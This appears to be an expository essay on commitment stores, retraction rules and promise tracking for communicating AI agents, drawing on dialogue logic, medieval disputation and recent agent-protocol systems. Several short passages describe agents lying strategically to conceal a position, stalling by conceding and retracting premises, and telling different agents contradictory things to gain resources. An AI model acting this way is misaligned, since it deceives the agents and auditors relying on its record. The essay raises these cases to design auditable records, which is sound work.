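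In the migration agent's case, the backup agent states p, which it may do because the migration agent has conceded p. This attacks the migration agent's concession "if p then q", and the only defence is to state q. Krabbe thinks "attack" is a bad word here, since there is no point in attacking a concession that helps you. He reads the move as a question that offers the opponent a choice between challenging p and accepting p together with q. On this reading, an agent that concedes "if p then q" accepts that it can no longer withhold consent to q once it has also conceded p.

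In Krabbe's example, Abelard defends a theological position and Eloise criticises it on its own terms. She proposes that if God is omnipotent, God can create a stone that God cannot lift. She has to show that Abelard cannot reject this while he keeps his other tenets, but she doesn't have to believe it herself. If she succeeds, she has shown what Abelard's position commits him to, not whether such a stone is possible. The same applies to the two agents and their backup.

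The game does not reduce the computational difficulty, since finding a winning strategy can still take a long search. But an agent that alleges a far-fetched consequence now has to do the searching and show that it follows. The builder can also choose the logic. Krabbe notes that Lorenzen's rules can yield intuitionistic logic, which does not accept "a or not a" as a general law, and that a change in the rules yields classical logic instead. Under the intuitionistic rules, nobody can make an agent grant that the backup either is or is not complete.

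### The medieval version and its trap

In the medieval Obligation game, or disputation *de obligationibus*, the order of the questions changes what the respondent must grant. The opponent posits a starting statement, usually a false one. If the respondent admits it, the opponent puts forward more statements one by one, and the respondent concedes, denies or doubts each. According to Uckelman's *Medieval Disputationes de obligationibus as Formal Dialogue Systems* (2012), Walter Burley wrote in a standard treatment from around 1302 that the opponent tries to make the respondent grant something impossible that the starting statement doesn't require.

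The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Obligationes* sets out Burley's rules. The respondent must concede any statement that follows from the posited statement, everything he has conceded and the opposite of everything he has denied, taken together. He must deny any statement that conflicts with these taken together. Any other statement is "irrelevant", and he concedes it if he knows it is true, denies it if he knows it is false, and otherwise doubts it.

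Suppose the backup in fact succeeded and nobody deleted any logs. An auditing agent says to the migration agent, "Let us posit that the backup failed", and the migration agent admits this for the sake of argument. The auditing agent then puts forward two more statements, and the table shows the result for each order.

| Step | Disjunction first | Accusation first |
|---|---|---|
| Posited | The backup failed: admitted | The backup failed: admitted |
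| 1 | "The backup did not fail, or you deleted the logs": conceded, because it is irrelevant and true | "You deleted the logs": denied, because it is irrelevant and false |
| 2 | "You deleted the logs": conceded, because it follows | "The backup did not fail, or you deleted the logs": denied, because it conflicts with what went before |

Every reply in the table is correct under Burley's rules, but in the middle column the migration agent has granted an accusation that has nothing to do with the backup. Whenever the respondent admits a p that is known to be false, the opponent can get the respondent to grant any q that is consistent with p by proposing "not p, or q" and then q.

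Some scholars have read these disputations as a theory of counterfactual reasoning, about what would be the case if p were true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the trap as an objection to that reading, because the trap would let us reason from any known falsehood to anything consistent with it. The mistake is granting the disjunction "the backup did not fail, or you deleted the logs." The respondent grants it only because the backup did not fail, which is the fact it had agreed to set aside. An agent that reasons under a supposition should therefore refuse to grant anything whose only support is that the supposition is false.

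The medieval rules include one protection worth copying, which is that the respondent's obligations end when the opponent calls "time's up". If the record likewise marks where a supposition begins and ends, nobody can carry the concession about the logs into the permanent store.

Roger Swyneshed, writing in the early 1330s, changed the rule so that each statement was tested against the posited statement alone, ignoring earlier answers. Read (2013) says that Swyneshed and his contemporary Richard Kilvington disliked the dynamic nature of Burley's rules. Under Swyneshed's rule, the migration agent concedes the disjunction and denies the accusation, whichever comes first. But it has then accepted that the backup failed, granted that either the backup did not fail or the agent deleted the logs, and denied deleting the logs. These three cannot all be true. The order of the statements no longer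 matters, but the answers as a whole can be inconsistent. For a commitment record, that is worse than depending on order, because the record exists largely to show whether an agent's answers are consistent.

Burley's rules keep a respondent's commitments consistent but can require different answers to the same question. Suppose a respondent admits that the fault is in the disk or the network. It knows the network is fine and knows nothing about the disk. If asked whether the fault is in the disk, it must say it doesn't know. If it then denies that the fault is in the network and is asked about the disk again, it must concede that the fault is there. An auditor who flags every changed answer as an inconsistency will therefore flag a respondent that reasoned correctly.

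Hamblin included a version of the medieval disputation game in *Fallacies*. Pavlova (2017) points out in *What Hamblin's Formal Dialectic Tells About the Medieval Logical Disputation* that this version allows only "true" and "false", so the respondent can't doubt anything. It also lacks the body of common knowledge that Catarina Dutilh Novaes's later formalization uses for irrelevant statements. Uckelman rebuilds the disputation within Prakken's framework for dialogue systems. The opponent's commitment store stays empty, and the respondent's only grows. Each concession rules out every possible situation in which the conceded statement is false, and the respondent loses if no situation is left.

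Under the general rules of her version, the respondent may concede, deny or doubt any statement, and anyone can check that it did one of the three. Burley's own rules require a particular reply, and for irrelevant statements the right reply depends on what the respondent knows. An auditor can't check what it knows from the transcript, so the remedy, as with the assertion attitudes, is to tie such replies to public files.

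### Permissive and rigorous dialogues

In Lorenzen's games and the medieval disputations, no one can take back a concession, whereas in Hamblin's dialogues participants can do so at almost any point. Walton and Krabbe combined the two traditions by defining a rigorous and a permissive kind of persuasion dialogue. As Krabbe describes them, the rigorous kind addresses one issue using clearly expressed commitments, and the only retractions allowed are those that end the dialogue. In the permissive kind, participants explore a more complicated dispute and may change their minds, within limits.

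Permissive and rigorous dialogues work best together. Suppose the migration agent refuses to concede that the backup is complete, although the backup agent thinks the migration agent's earlier concessions imply it. In a permissive dialogue they could repeat themselves forever. Walton and Krabbe's combined model lets the backup agent demand a rigorous dialogue on that one point. If the backup agent loses, the permissive dialogue resumes where it stopped. If it wins, the migration agent must concede the point. Krabbe explains that the loser can retract this concession later only by also retracting at least one of the earlier concessions that the winner used. The migration agent would therefore have to say whether it was retracting its concession that the log is clean or its concession that a clean log implies a complete backup.

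Hidden commitments, Walton's "dark side" of a store, belong to the permissive kind. Krabbe adds that even their holder may not be aware of them. In his example, Peter argues that the fine skating weather will last because the almanac says so. When Olga is unimpressed, Peter reminds her that she has always said she trusts the almanac completely, and she admits that she does. Under one possible rule, she can't retract this for the rest of the dialogue, because giving up something so basic to her position would in effect start a different conversation.

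An agent could easily exploit this rule by telling another, "You have always said so." The allegation is easy to make, and if the other agent gives in, it can't withdraw the concession. Inferring commitments from conduct is even riskier. Walton imagines a man, Smith, who preaches family values but stays in a business meeting when his sick daughter needs him. His wife can reasonably ask what he is really committed to, but his conduct doesn't settle the answer. Similarly, an agent that skipped a checksum may hold that checksums are unnecessary, or it may have made a mistake. A record that outsiders will audit should include a hidden commitment only if whoever alleges it can point to the earlier transcript or configuration file that contains it.

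### When a speaker may take something back

Krabbe starts from two conflicting intuitions about retraction. A critical discussion is supposed to end a dispute, so every successful one ends with somebody retracting a claim or a doubt. But retraction can also make argument impossible. In one of his examples, a speaker admits that a witness is trustworthy, hears the conclusion that we must accept the witness's statement, and replies that perhaps the witness isn't trustworthy after all. The speaker is withdrawing a premise the other side relied on, not denying having granted it, so a perfect record of who said what doesn't help.

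His solution is to make the rule depend on the kind of commitment. He offers the scheme as a preliminary sketch.

| Commitment | Must its holder defend it? | Can its holder retract it? | Must the holder justify the retraction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion | Yes | Yes | No |
| Free concession | No | Yes, in a permissive dialogue | No |
| Presumption, which stands until somebody gives evidence against it | No | Yes | Yes |
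| Principle, such as a hidden commitment brought to light | No | Not in the same dialogue | Does not arise |
| Axiom, agreed by all for the whole dialogue | No | Only by abandoning the dialogue | Does not arise |

It may seem odd that a speaker can drop an assertion without giving a reason but has to justify dropping a presumption. Krabbe's explanation is that someone who retracts an assertion under challenge is giving in, and the winner has no need to ask why. This makes sense in an argument but much less in shared work. If the backup agent withdraws "the backup is complete" after the migration agent has wiped the old server, the migration agent urgently needs to know why. A builder should probably treat any report that another agent has acted on as a presumption. (None of this covers promises, which a debtor cannot end by retracting.)

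If agents can retract concessions freely, one can stall by conceding a premise, waiting for the other to build an argument on it, then withdrawing it and starting again with the next premise. The stalling agent only has to write a sentence each round, while the other has to construct an argument. If retraction is banned, an agent can trap another by asking questions before the other has seen the evidence and holding it to its answers. A ban also stops honest agents from correcting mistakes. A backup agent that discovers a corrupted file at noon can't correct what it said at eleven, so its claim stays in the shared record even though it knows the claim is false. Walton's inquiry dialogues generally don't allow retraction, but they depend on nobody asserting anything before establishing it, and few working agents meet that standard.

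Walton and Krabbe restrict retraction by giving it consequences, and Krabbe says it should be "just a bit costly". One consequence is that a speaker who withdraws a premise loses the rest of that argument too. Suppose the backup agent argues that the backup is complete because the log shows no errors and the log records every failure. The migration agent questions whether the log records every failure, and the backup agent withdraws that premise. The other premise can't support the conclusion alone, so the backup agent loses it too, along with any reasons the agent gave for the withdrawn premise. Krabbe wants to spare participants from disputing parts of an argument that has already failed. After a comment by Chris Reed, Krabbe clarified that the rule removes a companion premise only when the two premises support the conclusion jointly. An independent reason for the same conclusion stays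 in the commitment store.

A rule that removes all of an argument's premises when one is withdrawn lets an agent erase a statement it regrets. For example, an agent that said the log shows no errors could erase that statement by withdrawing a weak premise from the same argument. A builder who wants factual reports to stay on the record should have agents enter them as separate claims.

The other consequence is that a speaker who has conceded every premise of an opponent's argument must also concede the conclusion, and can avoid doing so only by withdrawing a premise. If the opponent supported that premise with further reasons, the speaker must withdraw one of those as well, and so on. The speaker may eventually reach a presumption that it can't drop without justification, or an assertion that its own arguments need. The rule can still favour a quibbler who always withdraws the premise that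 the opponent will need longest to re-establish.

### Why deleting one line is not enough

Suppose the migration agent has explicitly conceded q, so its store is {p, if p then q, q}, but then doubts the backup and retracts q. Deleting q leaves p and "if p then q", which together imply q. Snaith uses a store of exactly this form to show the problem. If the record closes stores under implication, q stays in the store despite the retraction. If it lists only what agents have said, q is gone, but the backup agent can bring it back with one short argument.

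| Repair | What remains | Does q still follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete q | p; if p then q | Yes |
| Delete q and p | if p then q | No |
| Delete q and "if p then q" | p | No |
| Delete all three | Nothing | No, but the agent loses more than it needs to |
| Delete q and weaken the conditional | p; if p and r, then q | No, unless the agent also accepts r |

The second repair withdraws the concession that the log is clean. The third keeps that concession but withdraws the claim that a clean log means a complete backup. Weakening the conditional is often closest to what people mean when they change their minds. For example, r might be "the storage check passed", so that a clean log is enough only if the storage check passed too. Logic rules out the first repair and shows that deleting everything is unnecessary, but it doesn't determine which of the remaining repairs to choose.

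Philosophers and computer scientists have studied the same choice for private beliefs. The standard theory is called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It describes an ideally rational believer whose beliefs include everything they imply. Expansion adds a belief without checking for consistency. Contraction removes a belief, along with enough others that the rest no longer imply it. Revision adds a belief and gives up old ones where consistency requires it. The guiding principle is minimal change, and a ranking called entrenchment orders beliefs by how reluctant the believer would be to lose them. If the migration agent ranks the log above the general rule about logs, it keeps p and drops "if p then q".

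Girle (1997), in *Belief Sets and Commitment Stores*, argues that withdrawing a commitment and contracting a belief set are essentially the same process. This is right about the logic, since both must handle the store {p, if p then q, q} in the same way. It is less convincing about what makes a withdrawal good. Contracting a belief set affects only the believer, so it makes sense to choose the repair that disrupts the believer least. A retraction also affects the agents who relied on the entry, and the least disruptive repair for the migration agent may ruin the backup agent's case.

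Recovery, one of the original AGM rules, also fits dialogue badly. Under this rule, a believer who removes q and later adds it back regains every belief lost with it. This is possible because a belief set that contains p also contains "if q then p", which can remain after p is removed. The migration agent might withdraw q and p, then learn from a storage report that the backup is complete after all, and say so. Under recovery, it would again be committed to a clean log, which it has not mentioned since withdrawing p. A store that lists only what agents have said avoids this, because nobody ever said "if q then p".

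Snaith takes minimal change from AGM but replaces the entrenchment ranking with a count of affected arguments. He criticises Walton and Krabbe for not explaining which supporting statements a speaker should withdraw when two repairs delete the same number. In his method, the agent counts how many of its arguments each repair would add, remove, or change between acceptable and unacceptable. In his worked example, an agent has to give up a conclusion that rests on two premises and a rule. Dropping one of the premises affects five arguments. Dropping the rule takes two steps, because the agent also has to accept a reason against it, but it affects only four arguments, so the agent drops the rule.

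The count includes arguments that the agent has not made yet, because a retraction now may leave it unable to use them later. The count is therefore part of the agent's strategy, like the assertion attitudes, and not part of the protocol. Snaith also shows that a losing agent can use the same calculation to decide whether to lie. It can compare its least damaging retraction with its least damaging lie, and work out what it must avoid saying afterwards to keep the lie hidden. In his example, a government minister opposes welfare spending because of a coming war that he won't disclose. He can instead say that the money has to go to education, although he doesn't believe it.

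A protocol can't prevent such lies, but it can require any agent that retracts q to name its repair in the same turn. If the migration agent announces that it no longer accepts "if p then q" but relies on that rule an hour later, the other agents can hold it to the announcement.

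## Recording promises to act

The migration agent wants to keep a spare copy of the database elsewhere before it wipes the old server. A storage agent offers it disk space for $10, payable before noon, and promises to have the space ready within three hours of payment. A store that only lists claims can't represent this offer, because the entry has to change when the migration agent pays, when the storage agent provides the space, and when either misses its deadline.

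### The standard form

The usual way to write a practical commitment is C(debtor, creditor, condition, result). It means that the debtor owes it to the creditor to bring about the result if the condition holds. The storage agent's offer becomes:

C(storage agent, migration agent, $10 paid before noon, space ready within three hours of payment)

For a promise with no condition, the third place contains "true", which always holds.

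The creditor is the party to whom the debtor made the promise, even if someone else benefits from it. Singh's *Commitments in multiagent systems*, an essay on the first twenty years of the idea, gives the example of a shipper who promises a merchant to deliver a package to a customer. The merchant is the creditor, and the customer appears only in the promised result. A constable's promise to a district attorney to serve a subpoena has the same form, though the citizen who receives the subpoena probably would not consider it a benefit.

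Singh also gives every commitment a context, the organisation in which it arises. For a sale on eBay, the context is eBay, which can penalise a seller who doesn't deliver. The four-place form has no field for the context, so a builder who wants the record to show who enforces a promise needs to add a fifth.

### One purchase in six states

| State | What has happened | What the storage agent owes |
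|---|---|---|
| Conditional | It made the offer at 9:00, and nobody has paid | Nothing yet, but payment would bind it |
| In force ("detached") | The migration agent paid $10 at 11:00 | Space before 14:00 |
| Satisfied ("discharged") | The space was ready at 13:00 | Nothing more |
| Expired | Noon passed without a payment of at least $10 | Nothing |
| Violated | The migration agent paid at 11:00, and 14:00 passed without any space | It has broken its promise |
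| Cancelled | It withdrew the offer at 10:00 | Nothing, though it may face a penalty |

All the states except the last follow Cupid, the language that *Azorus* (Chopra, Baldoni and colleagues, 2025) uses to specify commitments. Cupid works out the state of a promise from the times of the messages, so nobody has to announce a violation. It treats a payment at exactly noon as late. It has no event for cancellation, so a builder has to add one.

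The storage agent may also provide the space before it receives any money. This satisfies its promise, but the migration agent then owes nothing unless it has made its own promise, C(migration agent, storage agent, space ready, $10 paid). The record therefore needs both promises to protect both agents.

A promise can also be conditional on the violation of another. In the purchase that Chopra and colleagues use as their example, the seller promises to ship if the buyer pays on time, and to refund at least the payment if it breaks the first promise. If the buyer pays just after the deadline, the first promise has already expired without coming into force. The seller therefore can't violate it, so the refund promise never comes into force either. The seller then has the money but owes no goods, and although the protocol allows a refund, none of the listed commitments requires one. Protocols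 that copy this pattern need a separate promise to refund late payments.

### Who may change a promise

*An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (Singh, 1999) identified the key operations on commitments. The table shows how each operation affects C(x, y, r, u) and who is entitled to perform it, according to Singh's later essay. Here x is the debtor, y is the creditor and z is a newcomer.

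| Operation | Who performs it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Create | The debtor, x | Adds C(x, y, r, u) to the record |
| Discharge | Normally the debtor, by bringing about u | Satisfies the promise |
| Cancel | The debtor, x | Ends the promise |
| Release | The creditor, y | Ends the promise |
| Delegate | The debtor, x | Replaces the debtor, giving C(z, y, r, u) |
| Assign | The creditor, y | Replaces the creditor, giving C(x, z, r, u) |

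The storage agent might delegate its promise to another provider, and the migration agent might assign its claim on the space to the backup agent. After a delegation, the record should still show which agent made the original promise, because that agent may remain liable.

Singh lets a debtor cancel at will, but a promise still has force because the context, such as a marketplace, can attach consequences to the cancellation. If a tsunami destroys a merchant's factory and the merchant refunds the customer, the marketplace may accept the cancellation. If the merchant cancels because it can now get a higher price, the marketplace may revoke its credentials or pursue it for fraud. Singh calls this regulation and contrasts it with regimentation, which prevents bad behaviour. Regimentation suits a system in which one engineer controls every agent. When the agents belong to different owners, regulation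 is usually the realistic option. It depends on a record that distinguishes a cancellation from a release and includes the debtor's reason.

### Defining messages by the promises they make

A traditional protocol lists the legal sequences of messages. In *Flexible Protocol Specification and Execution* (2002), Yolum and Singh objected that this limits how flexibly agents can carry out a protocol, and instead defined messages by their effects on commitments. Their *Commitment Machines*, published the same year, defines a protocol by a set of meanings, a set of actions with their effects, and a set of acceptable final meanings. For the storage purchase without its deadlines, this method gives four messages.

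| Message | Sender | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | Storage agent | Creates C(storage agent, migration agent, payment, space) |
| Accept | Migration agent | Creates C(migration agent, storage agent, space, payment) |
| Pay | Migration agent | Makes "payment" true |
| Provide | Storage agent | Makes "space" true |

Under Singh's test, agents comply if none of them ends the exchange as the debtor of a promise that is in force but unsatisfied, so nobody has to list the acceptable orders in advance. The agents may go through offer, pay and provide, or through offer, accept, provide and pay. They may also stop after the offer, because its condition never came true. But if they stop after offer and pay, the storage agent fails the test, and if they stop after offer, accept and provide, the migration agent does.

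*Commitment Machines*, by Yolum and Singh, also shows how to compile such a protocol into a finite-state machine, a fixed set of states and the moves between them. Singh explains that simple agents that cannot reason about promises can run this machine. It may also cover more scenarios than a designer would think of, but it loses some of the original protocol's flexibility.

Agents can keep all their promises and still make no progress. After offer and accept, the storage agent may wait for the money while the migration agent waits for the space. Neither condition has come true, so neither agent has broken a promise, and an auditor who checks only compliance will find nothing wrong even if the purchase never happens. Chopra and colleagues describe the same deadlock in their example and suggest that a buyer who trusts the seller, or who is risking only a small sum, may be willing to pay first.

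The table of effects also has to be public before the conversation starts, because the same message can create different promises in different settings. A stock quote, for example, may be only a report of the price. Even when a quote is an offer, Singh notes, it may remain valid for thirty days between businesses but for one minute on an airline ticket.

### Where claims and promises obey different rules

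Singh's 2008 paper gives both kinds of commitment a formal semantics. Let R be the set of moments at which the condition r is true, and U the set of moments at which the result u is true. For each moment t, each debtor and creditor, and each R, a function D lists the propositions that the debtor claims if r holds. The dialectical commitment Cᵈ(r, u) exists at t if and only if U is a member of D(t, R).

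A practical commitment needs more structure because it is a commitment to bring something about. Let U* be the set of all periods that end with u true, which represent all the ways of bringing u about. A second function, E, returns a collection of sets of periods, and the practical commitment Cᵖ(r, u) exists at t exactly when U* is a member of E(t, R).

These definitions alone permit very few inferences. Singh adds the rules of reasoning one at a time, each as a constraint on D or E, so that a designer can leave out any that don't suit the application. Two natural rules work for claims but fail for promises without further constraints.

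| Rule | From | Infer |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting part of a condition | C(r and s, u), and r is true | C(s, u) |
| Joining results | C(r, u) and C(r, v) | C(r, u and v) |

Suppose a pharmacy promises to deliver medicine if the customer pays (r) and shows a prescription (s). The customer shows the prescription at nine, puts it away and pays at ten. We would expect the pharmacy to deliver, but in the logic "r and s" requires both to be true at the same moment, so the condition is never met. Combining the results of two promises causes a similar problem. A merchant who promises to ship goods and promises to send a warranty can do one on Monday and the other on Tuesday, but the combined promise would require both to happen at the same moment. Claims avoid this problem because the speaker is vouching for all of them now.

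An easy solution is to use only stable propositions, which stay true once they become true. "The customer has shown a prescription" is stable, while "the customer is showing a prescription" isn't. Messages between agents can arrive late or out of order, so a builder should write conditions and results this way in any case.

Under another of Singh's rules, C(r, u) stops being active once u holds. The rule applies to both promises and claims but fits promises better. The storage agent's promise should stop being active once the agent fulfils it. But the backup agent's claim that the backup is complete also stops being active once the agents establish this. If somebody finds a corrupted file the next day, an auditor will want to know who made the claim. The record should therefore mark such a claim as established and keep it.

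### Should the sender's state of mind matter?

Early agent communication languages defined messages by the sender's beliefs and intentions. Researchers also tried to reduce commitments between agents to mutual belief, in which each party believes something, believes that the other believes it, and so on without end.

Singh's main objection, that nobody outside an agent can check the agent's attitudes, also applies to the assertion attitudes. Suppose a trustworthy friend promises Singh a lift to the airport and doesn't turn up, perhaps because of an emergency. The friend has still broken his promise, and we can tell this from what happened. If the promise consisted of beliefs and intentions, we would have to establish those before we could say he had made a promise.

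Mutual belief also fails as a test of commitment in ordinary cases. Suppose Bianca offers to sell Alessia a camera only to stop her accepting another offer, and Alessia suspects this. They don't mutually believe that Bianca will supply the camera, but the offer still stands, and Alessia can complain if Bianca doesn't honour it. Where messages can take any length of time to arrive, agents also generally can't create new mutual beliefs by exchanging them, because however many acknowledgements they send, the sender of the last one can't be sure it arrived.

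Goals don't match promises either. An airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats owes a seat to every passenger, but it can't have the goal of boarding them all. (The rule for joining results doesn't expose the problem, because it combines only promises to the same creditor.)

The opposing view is that commitments alone don't explain why agents act. Recording a promise in a store doesn't make the storage agent provide any space. According to Singh, Cristiano Castelfranchi, an Italian cognitive scientist who helped develop the idea of social commitment, ties a commitment much more closely to the beliefs, goals and intentions behind it. Singh denies that these belong in the definition, but agrees that they matter for building agents and that a capable debtor is more likely to keep a promise that matches its goals. *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning*,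 by Meneguzzi, Telang and Singh, accordingly combines commitments with goals so that an agent can plan what to do about its promises.

Khan and Lespérance, who treat commitments as intentions, make a related criticism. They find it odd that an agent could promise to pay on receiving goods and then try to avoid receiving them. Singh replies that the debtor ought to avoid some conditions. For example, a vendor that promises a refund if it fails to deliver should not aim to fail.

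Singh has the better case where records are concerned. But a record gives little indication of whether an agent is likely to keep its word, so anyone choosing which agent to rely on needs other evidence. Adopting public definitions doesn't require a new message format. Fornara, Vigano and Colombetti define messages by their effects on commitments while keeping a syntax compatible with FIPA-ACL, an established agent language.

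### Must the creditor accept?

Castelfranchi argued in 1995 that a commitment exists only once the creditor has explicitly accepted it. Otherwise, an agent could present a threat as a promise by "committing" to harm the creditor. Singh holds that the debtor's word is enough. He points out that a malicious agent can do harm whether or not anyone accepts its promise, and that a creditor can ignore an unwelcome promise or release the debtor from it.

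His stronger argument is that a promise can bind before it is accepted. A customer who receives an offer often says nothing for a while and then buys. The merchant is bound during that silence, since the customer can take up the offer at any moment. If a commitment needs acceptance, the record has no entry for this period. Treating silence as acceptance doesn't help, because the record then can't distinguish an accepted promise from one still waiting for an answer.

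When acceptance matters, Singh makes it part of the commitment's condition. For example, Alessia wants to know today whether Bob will buy her goods tomorrow, so she makes the commitment C(Alessia, Bob, C(Bob, Alessia, goods, payment), goods). This binds her to send the goods once Bob commits to paying on receipt.

Singh's rule is the better default for AI agents because it records the debtor's statement immediately. But Castelfranchi is right that acceptance can matter, particularly when another agent intends to rely on the promise. A builder can accommodate both views by recording acceptance as a separate event with its own timestamp.

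### Three recent systems

*Azorus*, *Peach* and *Ahoy* build on information protocols, which specify what a sender must know before it can send a message. In the Blindingly Simple Protocol Language (BSPL), a message marks each piece of information as "in" if the sender must already know it, "out" if the sender supplies it for the first time, or "nil" if the sender must not know it. For example, a seller can't quote a price until it knows which item the buyer wants. If two messages supply the same piece of information, an agent can send only one of them. Designers use this rule to make acceptance and rejection mutually exclusive.

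Chopra and colleagues built *Azorus* to add commitments to such protocols. Its agents don't use language models. Programmers write the agents' beliefs, goals and plans in Jason, an established language. *Azorus* turns a list of commitments and a BSPL protocol into code that tracks the state of every promise and offers the agent only legal messages. Its example, a purchase involving a buyer, a seller and a bank, can unfold in 658 ways, too many for a programmer to handle one by one.

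Chopra and colleagues evaluate *Azorus* conceptually, by comparing short programs and showing where simpler ones go wrong. A program that tracks messages but not promises ships the goods even when the payment came too late, and one that tracks promises but doesn't enforce the protocol can send both the goods and a refund. These examples make a good case for using the two layers together, but they don't measure how much effort *Azorus* saves or how often it prevents mistakes.

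In *Peach*, Chopra, Christie and Singh (2026) address where the shared record is kept. Some systems have one central store, while in others each agent has only the messages it has sent and received. *Peach* lets a programmer write an agent once and run it on either kind of system. The team prototyped three adapters, the components that connect an agent to the infrastructure. One processes actions in batches, another processes each action immediately, and the third uses messages without a central store. They defined the adapters' behaviour formally but report no experiment, and they describe the use of *Peach* by language models as ongoing work. *Peach* leaves commitments to a higher layer.

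Still, their example shows that the infrastructure can affect what agents owe. A buyer tries to accept at 100 while the seller is quoting 90, and the protocol gives the seller priority in setting the price. If both actions fall into the same batch, the quote succeeds, the acceptance fails, and the buyer tries again at 90. Under the adapter that processes each action immediately, the rules imply that the acceptance would succeed at 100 if it arrived first. An auditor therefore needs to know which adapter was running and should not treat an attempted acceptance as a promise until the system has confirmed it.

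*Ahoy* (Joshi, Singh and Chopra, 2026) uses language-model agents and requires no protocol-specific code. A user chooses a protocol and a role and describes a goal in ordinary language. The model receives an explanation of BSPL and a commented copy of the protocol. Whenever an event occurs, an adapter gives the model the message history and the messages it may now send. The model picks one of these messages and fills in the details, and the adapter checks the result before sending it.

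Joshi and colleagues tested *Ahoy* with one model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Test | What the agent did | Model calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a pen | Took the $4 quote over the $5 one | 4 | 20 |
| Arranging packing | Requested labels and wrapping for several orders | 11 | 64 |
| Both roles at once | Sent or received 20 messages without mixing up the two protocols | 20 | 70 |
| Choosing a delivery, three runs | Chose express when the user was in a hurry, and otherwise standard | 3 per run | 35 per run |
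| New request during a purchase | Also bought a trolley, within its separate budget | 6 | 14 |

The adapter never rejected a message the model proposed, and no run broke the protocol. This is encouraging, but it comes from only 50 model calls. Even if the calls were independent, 50 without an error would be consistent with an error rate of up to about 6%. Joshi and colleagues leave baseline comparisons, tests with parts of the system removed, and tests on other models to future work.

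The tests also check whether messages are legal, not whether agents keep their promises. *Ahoy* has no commitment layer, and its purchase protocol has no message for payment, so a buyer could accept a quote and never pay, and the transcript would show no violations. To detect the breach, a builder would have to add a payment message and a commitment like the ones in *Azorus*, with a deadline.

Joshi and colleagues suggest that agents should ask their users before making a new commitment, but not before routine steps to fulfil an old one. An agent can follow this advice only if it knows which messages create promises, which it could look up in a table of how messages affect commitments.

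## Extending the record from two parties to many

When two agents talk, the one not speaking is the hearer, and only the hearer can challenge a claim or let it stand. If the backup agent posts "the backup is complete" in a channel that several other agents read, the two-party rules still put the claim in that agent's store. But they don't determine whom the claim addresses, who may challenge it, who must answer a challenge, or what a reader accepts by saying nothing.

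### Who may challenge and who must answer

In *A Formal Argumentation Framework for Deliberation Dialogues*, Kok, Meyer and colleagues extend Prakken's reply tree from one proponent and one opponent to a group that has to choose a course of action. Any agent may attack or surrender to any other agent's move. If an auditing agent asks why the backup is complete, the backup agent may give a reason, and so may the migration agent.

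This changes what a surrender does. In their example, one agent supports a proposal with a premise, another asks why the premise is true, and a third says it isn't committed to the premise. The premise survives for now, because the agent that introduced it can still defend it. The challenge succeeds outright only when every agent has given way. (As written, the definition includes the challenger itself, although the suggested rules forbid agents from replying to their own moves. It should presumably read "every other agent".)

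Letting any agent answer a challenge uses what the whole group knows, but then no particular agent is at fault if the challenge goes unanswered. A builder who wants to audit the agents should probably require whoever made the claim to answer by a deadline, and let the others answer if they choose. An agent that only conceded the claim still has no duty to defend it.

Frank Dignum and Gerard Vreeswijk's early list of the problems of multi-party dialogue includes turn-taking and termination. In the system of Kok and colleagues, including Vreeswijk, agents speak in a fixed order and end each turn with an explicit "skip". The dialogue ends once there are more consecutive skips than agents, so three agents need four skips. This rule gives every agent a last chance to speak but prevents any agent from skipping repeatedly until another makes a mistake.

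### What a bystander's silence means

The backup agent, A, claims that the backup is complete (p). The migration agent, B, concedes p, and the storage agent, D, says nothing.

| Rule for silence | A's store | B's store | D's store |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | p | p (conceded) | empty |
| Consent | p | p (conceded) | p (by silence) |
| Consent only if addressed, and A addressed only B | p | p (conceded) | empty |
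| Consent only if addressed, and A addressed B and D | p | p (conceded) | p (by silence) |

Mackenzie wrote his consent rule for two parties. If ten agents make twenty claims each and nobody replies, the record gains 200 assertions and 1,800 silent concessions, one from each of the nine listeners to every claim.

If silence has no effect, D can read the channel while the others build a plan on p, and then reject p. The addressee rule limits this without binding every reader, so it's the best option for agents working together. It needs a list of addressees on each message, proof of delivery and a deadline for objections. The store should also mark the entry "by silence", so nobody later quotes it as something D said.

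Existing systems don't always keep the information this rule needs. Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra (2025), in *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations*, assume that every participant receives every message, so they don't record receivers. Their game sensibly lets an expert answer a question put to a colleague. D should likewise be free to challenge a claim addressed to B if D can see it.

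### One store per speaker or one per pair

For n agents, a record with one store per speaker needs n stores, while a record with one for each ordered pair of speaker and addressee needs n(n − 1), because what A told D is stored separately from what D told A. With separate stores for each pair, three agents need 6 stores and ten need 90.

Pairwise stores are worth the extra detail when agents can talk privately. Suppose A tells B that the backup is complete, then tells D that it isn't, hoping for more disk space. If A has a single store, it contains both statements, so the contradiction is obvious, but it doesn't show who heard which. With pairwise stores, an auditor can see that B relied on the first statement and D on the second. But each pairwise store is consistent on its own, so the auditor has to combine all of A's stores to find the contradiction.

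When every message goes to everyone, pairwise stores mostly add work. One announcement among ten agents produces nine identical entries, and a retraction has to remove all nine. The copies also don't record that the agents heard the announcement together. If A tells B and D something in one message, B knows that D heard it too, but if A tells them in separate private messages, B may not know that D was told.

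A simpler design keeps one store per speaker and labels each entry with its addressees. A program can extract any pairwise store from these stores, and the label distinguishes one message to two agents from two private messages. Promises need no label because each names its creditor. For privacy, the builder can restrict who may read an entry. *Posit Spaces* (McBurney and Parsons, 2003), a protocol for electronic commerce, similarly lets agents divide their stores into sections that only certain others can read, so two agents can make a private deal during a larger negotiation.

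### Winning against several opponents

Prakken's definitions of winning work for any number of participants. He calls the proponents and opponents of a topic t its adversaries, and everyone else is a third party. In pure persuasion, where commitments alone determine the result, participant w wins a finished dialogue d exactly when one of these conditions holds:

- w is a proponent of t, and t ∈ Cₐ(d) for every adversary a
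- w is an opponent of t, and t ∉ Cₐ(d) for every adversary a

Suppose the backup agent is the only proponent of "the backup is complete", the migration and auditing agents are opponents, and the storage agent is a third party. The table shows who is committed to the topic at the end.

| Backup agent | Migration agent | Auditing agent | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | Committed | Committed | Backup agent |
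| Committed | Committed | Not committed | Nobody |
| Not committed | Committed | Not committed | Nobody |
| Not committed | Not committed | Not committed | Migration and auditing agents |

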